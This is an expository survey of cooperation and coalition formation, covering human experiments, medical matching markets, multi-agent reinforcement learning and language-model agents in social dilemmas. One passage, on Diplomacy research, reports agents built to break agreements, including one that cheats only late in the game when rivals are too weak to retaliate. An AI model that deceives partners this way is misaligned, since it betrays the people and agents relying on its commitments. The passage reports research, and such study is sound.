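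The procedure was fairly successful at producing efficient outcomes, which required all three players to join. Within a round, strong players who became the agent often chose a division close to the Shapley value and the nucleolus. Over all rounds, however, players' earnings were much closer to equal, because groups tended to stop choosing agents who kept too much. The solution that fits best therefore depends on whether one looks at a single round or at all of them together.

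People with nothing at stake lean towards equality too. De Clippel and Rozen (2020, *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*) asked impartial observers to divide money among people who contributed different amounts to what each group could earn. A mixture of an equal split and the Shapley value described the observers' choices well. In the glove game, an even mixture of the two would give 1/2 to the owner of the left glove and 1/4 to each of the others, while the Shapley value alone would give 2/3 and 1/6. Of Shapley's four axioms, the observers' choices most clearly contradict the one that gives nothing to a player who contributes nothing, because any such mixture gives that player a share.

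### Do people find the core?

Groups seem to reach the core when it is easy to see. In *An Experimental Test of the Core*, Ordeshook, Winer and colleagues had groups of three or five people choose a policy by majority rule. Each policy was a point on a plane, people earned more the closer the group's choice was to their own ideal point, and nobody could pay anyone else. The seventeen experiments strongly supported the core as a prediction when it existed.

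In the twelve games with three people, distance was measured in city blocks, along streets instead of in a straight line. Suppose the ideal points are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2). The policy (1, 1) is 1, 1 and 2 blocks from them. For any two people, these distances add up to the distance between their ideal points, so no policy is closer to both, and (1, 1) is in the core. With straight-line distances, (1, 1) would not be in the core, because the first two people would both prefer (0.5, 0.5).

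People do worse when there are more players and the best group is less obvious. Collins and Etemadidavan (2022), in *Humans and the core partition*, had 31 people each play two versions of the glove game with six computer-controlled players. Each player owned a mix of left and right gloves, and the members of a group shared the proceeds from its pairs equally, which made the game hedonic. Players took turns proposing groups, a group formed if everyone in it accepted, and the human player decided when to stop. In about 42% of the 62 games, the human player ended up in a group that belonged to a core partition.

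One of the two games had a single core partition. Two of the computer players, E and G, could earn 2.5 each as a pair, more than either could get in any other group, so a stable partition had to keep them together. The person's best remaining option was a group with C, D and F, in which each member earned 1.75. Only 7 of the 31 people joined that group, while 16 earned 1.5 in a group that included B.

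The person could belong to 64 different groups, and somebody had to think of the right one and propose it. But the computer players picked their proposals at random, so the experiment is better evidence of how one person searches than of how seven people would negotiate.

### Talk and punishment

Unenforced promises are harder to explain than coalition agreements that the experimenter enforces. Suppose eight people fish in a lake. For each hour they fish, they earn 12 minus the total number of hours fished by all eight, the same formula as in the market with three firms. In the Nash equilibrium, each person fishes for 1.33 hours and the group earns 14.2. If the group fished for only six hours in total, it would earn 36. Selfish players should ignore any promise to cut back, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

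In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) questioned the common assumption that people who share a resource cannot make credible commitments without an outside enforcer. They let some groups talk, either once or repeatedly, let others pay to fine each other, and let others talk once and then use fines. Talking alone raised the groups' earnings, especially when repeated. Fines alone achieved little because their cost used up most of what the groups gained by using less of the resource. The groups that did best talked first and then chose to have a system of fines.

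Both results are hard to explain with the theory of self-enforcing agreements, because in the last round a selfish player would neither keep a promise nor pay to punish someone who had broken one. One reply is that an experimenter controls how much money people earn but not how much they mind breaking their word. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who would give up more than 1 to avoid breaking a promise will keep it, and once that player's payoffs include this preference, the game is no longer a dilemma. The experiments therefore count more against the assumption that people care only about money than against the idea of equilibrium.

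Later work showed that the result depends on who holds the power to punish. *Building the Leviathan* (2016) studied 350 people in fixed groups of five over 20 rounds. In one condition, all players had the same power to punish and paid 1 for every 1 they took from another player. Deterrence is expensive at that rate. In the common-fund game with ten people, a player gains 0.8 by keeping a coin, so the others would have to spend at least 0.8 to deter it.

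In a second condition, people could transfer their punishment power to other members, who could then punish more cheaply. A third condition imposed the same history of transfers, person by person, on groups whose members had no choice. Groups with equal power failed to stop free-riding, whereas those that could choose whom to empower sustained cooperation. They had in effect appointed an enforcer, although nothing obliged that person to act in the group's interest.

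People may also decline to join a group that would bind them. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* tested models like the one for climate treaties. As the theory predicts, few players joined when members had to do whatever was best for the coalition as a whole. Asking less of members did not attract more players, which casts some doubt on the idea that countries can get a large treaty simply by making it less demanding.

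### Stable and unstable markets for British doctors

When people can make firm agreements, they may make them too early. In the 1960s British medical graduates needed two six-month posts, one medical and one surgical, before they could register fully as doctors. Supervising consultants competed for good students by making offers earlier and earlier, and by the end of the decade they were hiring some students a year and a half before graduation. As in the lunch game, two people who met early had a reason to settle before anyone else could make an offer. Students who accepted early often regretted it, and some broke their agreements when a better post came up.

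The same thing had already happened in the United States, where by 1944 hospitals were appointing interns two years ahead. When the medical schools imposed a later date, the scramble moved to the last few hours, and by 1949 hospitals thought that even 12 hours was too long to let a student consider an offer. In 1952 a central clearinghouse began matching students to hospitals from the rankings each submitted. Participation was voluntary, but about 95% of graduates took part and accepted the post they got. Like Gale and Shapley's procedure for marriages, its procedure always produced a stable matching. But in the 1970s participation fell among married couples, who needed two jobs in the same area and for whom the matches were often unstable.

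*A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets* (Roth, 1991) used the British markets to test whether stability explained this success. Several regions of the National Health Service had copied the American idea with different procedures, and Roth obtained precise descriptions of seven schemes.

| Scheme | How it chose matches | Stable? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 1966 | Lowest product of the two rankings first | Not always | Ended about 1981, after two restarts |
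| Newcastle, 1967 | Lowest product of the two rankings first | Not always | Ended in 1981 |
| Edinburgh, 1967 | Consultants' first choices first | Not always | Replaced about 1969 |
| Edinburgh, 1969 | Gale and Shapley's procedure | Yes | Survived |
| Cardiff, about 1971 | Gale and Shapley's procedure | Yes, with rare exceptions | Survived |
| London Hospital, 1973 | Highest total score | Not always | Survived |
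| Cambridge, 1978 | Highest total score | Not always | Survived |

In Newcastle and Birmingham, the computer multiplied the student's ranking of the consultant by the consultant's ranking of the student, and made the matches with the lowest products first. Suppose a consultant and a student rank each other third, for a product of 9. A second student ranks the same consultant first but is the consultant's sixth choice, for a product of 6. The computer therefore matches the consultant with the second student. In Roth's example, the first student also ends up with a sixth choice, so that student and the consultant would both prefer each other to the matches they got.

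They could have avoided this by privately agreeing to rank each other first, because a product of 1 always has top priority. Every such deal makes honesty riskier for everyone else. Suppose a consultant and a student rank each other fourth, and everyone they prefer has already made a deal. They are now the best available to each other, but their product is 16, so the consultant could easily end up with his fifteenth choice if that student ranks him first, giving a product of 15. Shortly before Newcastle gave up its scheme, up to 80% of students and consultants were using the computer only to register a first choice.

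The health service made these matches compulsory, but this didn't help, because people made their private deals before the match. Under Gale and Shapley's procedure, two people can still secure each other by each ranking the other first, but they cannot both gain by it, so they have little reason to make a deal.

Roth also found that the successful schemes were less stable than the theory of the core would require. Each student needed two posts, so even if no student and consultant could both gain by making their own arrangement, a larger group could still all gain by exchanging posts. The Edinburgh and Cardiff schemes lasted anyway, and Roth concludes that people stay in a scheme if opportunities to defect are rare, hard to find or open mainly to large groups. This fits the glove experiment, where most people never found the group of four in which they would have earned more.

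London and Cambridge are the awkward cases. The London Hospital scored each match by adding points for both sides' rankings, with 20 for a first choice, 14 for a second, 9 for a third and 5 for a fourth, and looked for the set of matches with the highest total. This could separate a student and a consultant who had ranked each other first. In one of Roth's examples, keeping such a pair together leaves two other people with their third choices and gives a total of 98 points, while splitting the pair gives 108.

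Roth's main explanation is that these were the smallest markets. Each served a single medical school with about 100 students in a class, where the leading students and consultants often knew each other. An administrator at the London Hospital wrote that the school had no legal right to stop anyone from declining a post, but that declining would be "pretty bad form". Social pressure may have kept people to their matches, as a contract would. People may also have learned to coordinate their rankings beforehand, since about 70% of the London matches were between first choices. In that case the final matching might have been stable after all, but Roth did not have the rankings needed to check.

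Seven schemes are too few to conclude much from survival alone. Four survived, and if survival had nothing to do with the procedure, the probability that both stable schemes would be among those four is 2/7. Cardiff had also adapted its procedure from Edinburgh's, so the two cases are not fully independent. The accounts of how the Newcastle and Birmingham schemes failed are stronger evidence, because administrators complained about the same kind of private deals that the procedure rewards.

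### The same comparison in a laboratory

The British regions differed in other ways besides their matching procedures. *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets* (Kagel and Roth, 2000) removed those other differences by recreating the comparison in a Pittsburgh laboratory. The main experiment had 72 participants in six sessions, each with six firms and six workers. Half of the firms and half of the workers were "high productivity". Participants earned about $15 for matching with a high-productivity partner, about $5 for matching with a low-productivity partner, and nothing if they were left unmatched.

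Each market had three periods. Matching cost each partner $2 in the first period, $1 in the second and nothing in the last. Waiting would have been best for everyone, but firms could make only one offer per period, so a firm that waited until the last period and was refused would be left unmatched. After ten such markets, a clearinghouse made the last-period matches in the next fifteen. Three sessions used Newcastle's procedure and three used Gale and Shapley's, with identical instructions.

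Without a clearinghouse, hiring unravelled as it had in Britain. The total cost of early matches rose from $5.46 per market in the first five markets to $7.74 in the next five. By the last five markets, it had fallen to $1.74 under Gale and Shapley's stable procedure, with nobody matching in the first period, but was still $6.14 under Newcastle's. High-productivity players had good reason to match early under Newcastle's procedure, because 14% of them ended up with low-productivity partners, compared with 3.3% under the stable one. Such a mismatch cost them about $10, while matching early cost $1 or $2.

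The difference between the procedures depended on how much a mismatch cost. In five other sessions, Kagel and Roth cut the value of a match between two high-productivity players by $5, so that a mismatch cost those players about $5 instead of $10. Early matching among them dropped by about half as soon as either clearinghouse opened, and did not change significantly afterwards. An unstable procedure seems to do most harm when a bad match costs a lot compared with hiring early.

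The laboratory also let researchers observe forbidden early deals, which market histories often miss because people tend to hide them. Roth had supposed that most people would try a new clearinghouse, then stay or leave depending on how it treated them. In the experiment, however, high-productivity players kept trying to match early, much as before. Some failed because several firms wanted the same worker, and ended up in the clearinghouse by accident. Under the stable procedure they did well there, and workers began to turn down early offers while firms were still making them. From the twentieth market onwards, high-productivity workers refused every offer made in the first period. Kagel and Roth suggest that organisers of real clearinghouses, who mostly concentrate on persuading employers, might do better to pay more attention to workers.

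Participants in the experiment could earn at most about $40 and went through 25 markets in one session, whereas a young doctor enters such a market once or twice with a career at stake. The speed of the change in the experiment is therefore not a reliable forecast for a real profession. But the same pattern appeared with six jobs in Pittsburgh, a few hundred in a British region and some 20,000 in the United States, which makes it less likely that either the small stakes or the peculiarities of British medicine produced it.

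Stability has not always been enough to keep a clearinghouse going. Law firms in Vancouver left a stable scheme in 1995, although Ontario and Alberta kept it. In 1997, American periodontists, who specialise in gum disease, left one that other dental specialties continued to use. Niederle and Roth studied the clearinghouse for new gastroenterologists in the United States, which ran from 1986 until the late 1990s, in *The Effects of a Centralized Clearinghouse on Job Placement* (2007). After it closed, employers again made offers earlier each year and hired more locally, but wages did not seem to change.

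## Simulations with learning agents

The participants in Kagel and Roth's laboratory had 25 markets to learn in, and they already had habits from the rest of their lives. Software agents can start with no habits and play a game hundreds of thousands of times, so simulations show where trial and error leads when little else guides the players.

In reinforcement learning, an agent starts by acting mostly at random, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The simplest way to train several agents together is to let each one raise its own reward and treat the others as part of its surroundings. Suppose two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, however often the partner cooperates, so both learn to defect. If they start by choosing at random, their average reward falls from 1.5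 each to 1 as they learn.

Repeating the game makes cooperation possible in theory, but an agent has no reason to cooperate with a partner that is still acting at random, because such a partner does not reward cooperation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that agents that learn independently often end up in mutual defection.

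### Alliances that learners miss

In a zero-sum game with two players, neither can gain by helping the other. With three players, two may be able to win at the third's expense if they can trust each other. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) defines such a game as containing an alliance dilemma if some fixed policy for the third player leaves the other two in a social dilemma.

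To estimate how common alliance dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random games in which three players choose between two actions and share a total of 1. (A constant total has the same strategic effect as a total of zero.) If all three choose the same action, each gets a third. If one player differs from the others, that player gets a randomly drawn amount and the other two split the rest. They tried eleven policies for the third player in each game and found an alliance dilemma in 54% of the games. But their definition of a social dilemma is broad enough to include games like the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so some of these alliances would hold without enforcement once formed.

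Two simple three-player games show what goes wrong. In Matching, a player whose action differs from the other two players' gets nothing, and the others split the reward equally. In Odd One Out, that player gets the whole reward. Suppose the third player always plays one fixed action, and the first two can copy or oppose it.

| What the first two players do | Their payoffs in Matching | Their payoffs in Odd One Out |
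|---|---|---|
| Both oppose | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| First opposes, second copies | 0, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| Both copy | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3 |

In Matching, the first two players do best if both oppose. But if one opposes with probability x, the other gets x/2 by opposing and x/2 + (1 − x)/3 by copying. Copying is better unless the partner is certain to oppose, so the learners ended up copying from every starting point except the one where both were certain to oppose.

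In Odd One Out, two players are each tempted to oppose the third, but if both do, the third player takes everything. If the two choose independently, with the same probabilities, they do best by copying the third player three quarters of the time, which gives them 3/8 each on average. If they could agree to take turns winning, they would average 1/2 each. The learners drifted towards always opposing, which earned them nothing.

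### Contracts between learners

Hughes and colleagues tested contracts in a longer game called Gifting, where none of the three players has a fixed policy. Each starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or discard it. When these chips run out, whoever holds the most chips wins a prize of 1, and tied winners share it. A gift by itself only helps a rival, so everyone discarding all their chips is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and each player then gets a third of the prize. Two players who exchanged chips would beat the third and get half each, but each would gain by accepting a gift and giving nothing back.

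Three independent learners soon stopped giving and settled for the three-way draw. Hughes and colleagues then replaced one of them with a program that copied another agent's gifts. The copied agent learned to give, and the pair won half each. The learning method could thus produce exchange, but only when a partner already reciprocated.

Contracts solved this problem. On each turn, an agent could propose a contract that named a partner and an action for each of them. If two agents proposed the same contract, the software enforced it. When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, those two consistently shared the prize. When all three could sign, their rewards fluctuated during training as they competed to be in the winning pair. This version resembles the majority game, because any two players can take the whole prize and the rules favour no pair over another.

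In another version, agents could break their contracts, but an agent that had not kept its promise within six time steps lost 1. Such penalties create a problem that does not appear in an equilibrium analysis. Agents act at random at the start of training and break many of their contracts, so they stop signing any before they have learned to keep their promises. Hughes and colleagues avoided this by forcing the agents to propose some contracts at random during training. The agents first learned to sign contracts to discard chips, and later contracts to exchange them. They still gave fewer chips than agents with unbreakable contracts, probably because some partners did not keep their promises.

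### Learning to divide a prize

In Gifting, the rules determine how the winners share the prize. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) let agents bargain over the shares as well. Each of five agents had a weight, typically around 6, and a team needed a total weight of at least 15 to win. A randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a division of the prize. If everyone in the team accepted, the agreement was binding. If anyone refused, the game either continued with a new random proposer or ended with no one receiving anything. The agents trained on 500,000 games and then played with sets of weights they had not seen before.

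The learners did better than simple hand-written negotiators. A program that based its offers and demands on the agents' weights earned 17.8% of the prize on average, and one that used their Shapley values earned 18.5%. In groups made up entirely of learners, those in the same positions earned 20.3%. Five agents cannot average more than 20%, so this figure presumably gives some positions more weight than others. The programs were fairly weak opponents, since they picked a winning team at random and accepted an offer they considered exactly fair only half the time.

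Bachrach and colleagues then compared the learners' average shares with their Shapley values, which can differ a lot from their weights. With weights of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, any three agents can win, and so can four of the pairs: 6 and 9, 7 and 8, 7 and 9, and 8 and 9. The Shapley values are as follows.

| Weight | Share of total weight | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
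| 7 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Most of the learners' shares were close to their Shapley values. When power was very unequal, strong agents earned more than weak ones, but by less than the difference between their Shapley values. The shares matched the Shapley values more closely when Bachrach and colleagues used more similar weights, but this is a weaker test because an equal split would then fit almost as well.

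The learners were maximising their own rewards under a particular bargaining protocol, and an equilibrium of that protocol need not give each agent its Shapley value. Bachrach and colleagues derived an equilibrium for a simplified version with a fixed number of rounds, and its payoffs were correlated with the Shapley value but not identical to it. Computing the Shapley value was not the obstacle, since a small neural network could learn to predict it from the weights, and giving the learners the correct values made no visible difference to the results. The people in Nagel and colleagues' experiments, whose earnings were also more equal than the theory predicted, may have preferred equality, but the learners had no such preference.

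In a second version of the game, the agents moved around a grid and had to meet in the same coloured area to form a team. Their shares were again close to the Shapley value. But when the heaviest agent started further from these areas, its share fell sharply, because the others had time to agree before it arrived. As in the lunch game, an agent's bargaining power depended partly on who met first, which the characteristic function leaves out.

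### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They all move at once, and one player's army can support another's, so the players try to agree on joint plans before each move. The rules don't require them to keep their promises.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, started with agents that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. They then stopped the learning and added a procedure for pairs of agents to negotiate. In the simpler version, two agents could agree only not to attack each other on the next turn, while the fuller version let them agree on exactly what each would do. To judge a deal, an agent simulated the next turn with and without it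 and estimated how it would change both players' chances of winning. The agent looked for deals with a high product of the two gains, as in the Nash bargaining solution.

When the software enforced agreements, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not. When they could make only peace agreements, they won up to 56% more often. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, since each had more possible partners.

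Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their agreements. The more sophisticated of these agents chose the move that would be best if their partners kept their promises, and won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their own.

One defence was to refuse all further deals with an agent that had broken one, which greatly reduced the advantage of breaking agreements. Sanctions worked better. For the rest of the game after a broken agreement, a sanctioning agent chose moves that maximised its own chance of winning minus the offender's. When most agents were sanctioning agents, agents that broke promises whenever it seemed profitable won much less often than the sanctioning agents.

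An agent that cheated could still gain slightly by waiting for the right moment. Kramár and colleagues designed an agent that kept its agreements until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds for play against six sanctioning agents. The best version won 1.7% more often than its opponents with peace agreements and 1.0% more often with agreements on exact moves, and it kept at least 99.7% of its agreements in both cases. With peace agreements, the games in which it cheated lasted 101 turns on average, and it first cheated on turn 82. This resembles the last-round problem in repeated games, where little time remains for punishment.

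These agents punished cheats because Kramár and colleagues had programmed them to. Punishment can reduce the punisher's chance of winning, so agents that continued to learn might stop punishing. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was close to an equilibrium but not fully stable. The experiment shows that sanctions can protect agreements if agents are committed to using them, but it does not show that self-interested agents would keep using them.

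### Where learning falls short of the contract theorem

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that contracts with a single proposer lead to maximum welfare in every subgame-perfect equilibrium if the set of possible contracts is rich enough. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues also tested whether agents could learn to use such contracts. They trained groups of two, four or eight agents in five environments: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a traffic merge, and two games called Harvest and Cleanup. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly where few are left, so greedy picking can ruin the orchard. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone removes pollution from a river, and the cleaner gets no reward for doing so.

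An agent in these games has to learn both how to act under a contract and which contracts to accept. Learning both at once is difficult because even a good contract looks worthless if the agents haven't yet learned how to act under it. The training method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), therefore has agents practise under many different contracts before they learn which ones to propose and accept.

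Contracts generally raised welfare compared with independent learning, except in two-agent Harvest and the public goods game. The experiments met the theorem's requirements for perfect enforcement and a single proposer, but not for a rich set of contracts, because the researchers wrote a small family of suitable contracts for each environment. The theorem also describes behavior in equilibrium, which a learning method is not guaranteed to reach.

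A later test suggests that the choice of contracts matters a lot. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, ran MOCA on the prisoner's dilemma without a hand-picked set of contracts, and the agents soon settled on mutual defection. A large enough fine for defecting while the other agent cooperated would have solved the problem, but the agents never found a contract that both would accept. Zhu and colleagues were comparing MOCA with their own method, so they may not have got MOCA to perform as well as it can.

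In one method, agents commit to actions without paying each other. Each agent proposes an action for itself, sees what the others propose, and decides whether to accept the whole plan. If everyone accepts, the plan is binding. Otherwise, each agent chooses its action freely. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, each agent takes account of how changing its proposal would affect whether the others accept. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, and to defect whenever there was no agreement. They also learned to reject a plan in which they would cooperate while the other defected.

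Zhu and colleagues also compared this with the mediator from *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which learns to maximize the total reward of the agents that delegate to it. The mediator came second in the prisoner's dilemma. A version with extra constraints meant to give the agents no reason to leave settled on neither cooperation nor defection.

Some bargains require commitments that last longer than one round. In another of Zhu and colleagues' games, if only one player gives way, that player loses 1 and the other gains 2. If both or neither give way, both get 0. No plan for a single round benefits both players, but taking turns gives each of them 1 every two rounds. The agents learned to take turns once they could commit to several rounds at a time.

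The method also worked in a public goods game with up to ten agents, who accepted more than 99% of the joint plans. During training for these tests, Zhu and colleagues penalized proposals that would leave any agent worse off than with no agreement. The agents could still reject any proposal, but the penalty made them consider each other's interests when proposing plans, so the result does not show what purely self-interested proposers would learn.

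### Cooperation that depends on the training partners

Agents can also learn to cooperate without contracts if they train with suitable partners. Weis and colleagues trained agents on a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs that did not learn. Each program had its own randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round. The agents did not know which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to work out how it behaved and adapt during the game. The learning agents ended up cooperating with each other.

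Weis and colleagues traced this to extortion, in which an agent that adapts to its opponent can be pushed into an unequal bargain. Suppose an extorter cooperates 70% of the time after its opponent cooperates, and never after its opponent defects. With the usual payoffs, the opponent averages about 1.4 per round by always cooperating and about 1 by always defecting. So the opponent does better by cooperating, even though the extorter then gets about 2.3.

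When Weis and colleagues trained a new agent against one that adapted only within each game, the new agent learned to extort it. They then trained two extorters against each other. Each made it profitable for the other to cooperate more, and both gradually became cooperative.

This kind of mutual pressure is harder to apply in larger groups. In the common-fund game, a player who withholds a coin to punish one defector also hurts everybody else. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), which also looks for cooperation without changing the agents' rewards, considers only two-player games, because a player then knows who defected and can direct the punishment at them.

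The cooperation that Weis and colleagues found also depended on details of the training. Agents ended in mutual defection when they trained only with another learner, and also when they trained with the full mix of opponents but knew from the start which one they faced. The game and its payoffs were the same each time. Simulations like these can therefore show that agents are able to learn a form of cooperation, but we cannot use them to predict what agents with different training will do. This limit applies to the language models that Tewolde and colleagues asked to write their own contracts, because those models had learned from human writing before they played any games.

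## Experiments with language-model agents

A language model learns to predict what comes next from a large amount of text, and its developer then trains it to follow instructions. An agent built on one can read the rules of a game in plain English and start playing, whereas the agents in the simulations needed retraining for every new set of rules. An experimenter can therefore try contracts, mediators and repeated play in turn with the same agents and compare the results.

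### Six models and four dilemmas

For *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Newer models have since overtaken all six. Every combination of models played three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. In every prompt, the researchers told the agent to maximise its own points.

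One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0. Another was a common fund for three players that multiplied contributions by 1.5, so each player got back half of whatever they put in themselves. In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest more money with the second, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds. Each gets 10 if the first invests and the second shares, but the second gets 20 by keeping everything. So in equilibrium the first player doesn't invest, and each gets 4.

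In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. If both name 5, each gets 5, but a player who names 4 against a 5 gets 6. Whenever both name the same number above 2, either player would gain by naming one less, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

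Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players get on average if everyone defects, and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The table uses this scale for each game.

| Support for cooperation | Prisoner's dilemma | Common fund | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
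| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partners' records only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

In the trust game, the two players get 20 in total whenever the first invests, whether or not the second shares, so the scores measure only how often the first player invested.

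Without support, the newer models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but in the common-fund game it still kept its money in about 80% of cases. Earlier studies had attributed models' lower cooperation to step-by-step reasoning, but here the models without it defected too.

The agents had to write the contracts themselves, in four steps:

1. Each agent proposed a contract that gave a number for every action. A player who took an action with a positive number would collect that amount from the others, and a player who took one with a negative number would pay it to them.
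2. The agents saw all the proposals and approved as many as they liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random.
3. Each agent decided whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if everyone signed.
4. The agents played the game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, awarding 2 for cooperating and nothing for defecting has the same effect as the earlier contract, under which a lone defector pays 2. Agents proposed and chose mediators in the same way, but each agent then decided whether to delegate.

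Under both repetition and reputation, there was an 80% chance of another round, and agents saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Agents kept the same partners under repetition but met new ones each round under reputation. In the latter case, they saw the new partners' records, and in some cases also the records of those partners' earlier partners.

### Why mechanisms that are equal in theory differed in practice

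Theorem 1 of *CoopEval* shows that each mechanism can support full cooperation in equilibrium, but not how hard that equilibrium is to find and play. Once a good contract is in force, an agent has very little to work out, because cooperating is best whatever the others do. In the common-fund game, 94% of the proposed contracts had this property. The group also needs only one good proposal, so an agent that writes poor contracts can still sign another agent's.

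Mediators give agents more opportunities to make mistakes. In the traveller's dilemma and the trust game, no mediator can make delegating the best choice whatever the other player does, so an agent has to expect the other to delegate too. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate when they should have. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was best but then randomised to "stay unpredictable". In the common-fund game, a mediator that requires unanimity can fail if just one of the three players doesn't delegate, which may help to explain the low score of 0.47.

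Repeated play supports cooperation only if agents start by cooperating and then respond sensibly to each other. They did so in the prisoner's dilemma, but GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the common-fund game and the traveller's dilemma. In the common-fund game, punishing one defector also hurts the third player.

The results for reputation contradict the theory most directly, because agents cooperated less when they had the fuller records that the proof relies on. Agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Reputation cannot support cooperation unless a good record is rewarded. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, shorter records tended to improve the results, and so did a lower chance of another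 round, even though that should make cooperation harder. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models do not handle long histories well.

The ranking of mechanisms changes when agents lack confidence in each other but have no temptation to cheat. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt in which each player could get 5. The average payoff was 3.7 without any mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, 4.8 with repetition and 4.9 or more with either form of reputation. GPT-4o and Qwen still did badly with contracts, perhaps because the extra payments complicated a simple game.

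The prompts omitted the names of the games and the usual labels for the actions. This did not hide much, since Gemini identified "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the payoffs alone in one published answer. The models also did best in that game, which probably appears in their training data more than any other, so a high score there is weaker evidence of general skill than the 0.71 for contracts in the less famous traveller's dilemma.

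### What selection among models changed

People who use agents will presumably drop those that earn little. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with models that did not change how they played. The simulation started with equal numbers of each model and, over 1,000 steps, gave a larger share of the population to models that earned more against the current mix.

Without a mechanism, selection lowered the average score from 0.07 to 0.02, because the more cooperative GPT-4o lost out to the models that exploited it. With a mechanism, selection had the opposite effect. Scores rose from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition, and to 1.00 with both mediators and contracts. The models that spoiled cooperation were mostly also bad at earning points for themselves, so the population came to consist of models that cooperated with each other. (The calculation does not work for reputation, where partners change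 every round.)

This is encouraging, but selection can only favor strategies that are already present. None of the six models was built to exploit the others, for instance by writing contracts with misleading terms. Tewolde and colleagues leave the study of agents designed for a particular purpose to future work.

Average scores also don't show who gets the gains. In the common-fund game with contracts, a player gets 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. The average was 1.44, so agents contributed about 88% of the time. But Qwen averaged 1.78 and Claude only 0.85, less than if nobody had contributed. Claude's result varied widely between repeats. Free-riding at that rate would have lowered Claude's average by only about 0.15, so most of its loss must have come from payments it had agreed to. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". As in the theorem where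 a single proposer collects all the gains, a contract can raise total welfare but still be bad for someone who signs it.

### Letting agents choose their groups

*CoopEval* fixed who played with whom. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, let agents choose, and treated the choice as a hedonic game. They used six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, all models from 2024. Each agent had scores between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. The agents had to form groups to answer a question, and the members of a group S with s members shared its value equally:

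v(S) = (average over the three skills of the best score in S) − 0.15 × s^1.3.

The first term rewards groups that cover all the skills, and the second penalizes coordination overhead. In each round, the agents said whether they wanted to move, and one of them moved. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move, or after 30 rounds. Each of six methods was run for 400 episodes, 2,400 in total.

| How the groups formed | Share of episodes that ended Nash-stable |
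|---|---|
| At random | 28.3% |
| Agents asked directly | 41.8% |
| Each agent joins the group with the highest immediate payoff | 52.1% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% |
| Several lines of reasoning and a majority vote | 62.7% |
| Structured prompt | 73.2% |

With the structured prompt, agents assessed the members' skills, how well these complemented each other, the likely performance of each group and the effort needed to coordinate, and then stated a preference. Leaving out the step on complementary skills lowered the share the most, to 65.4%.

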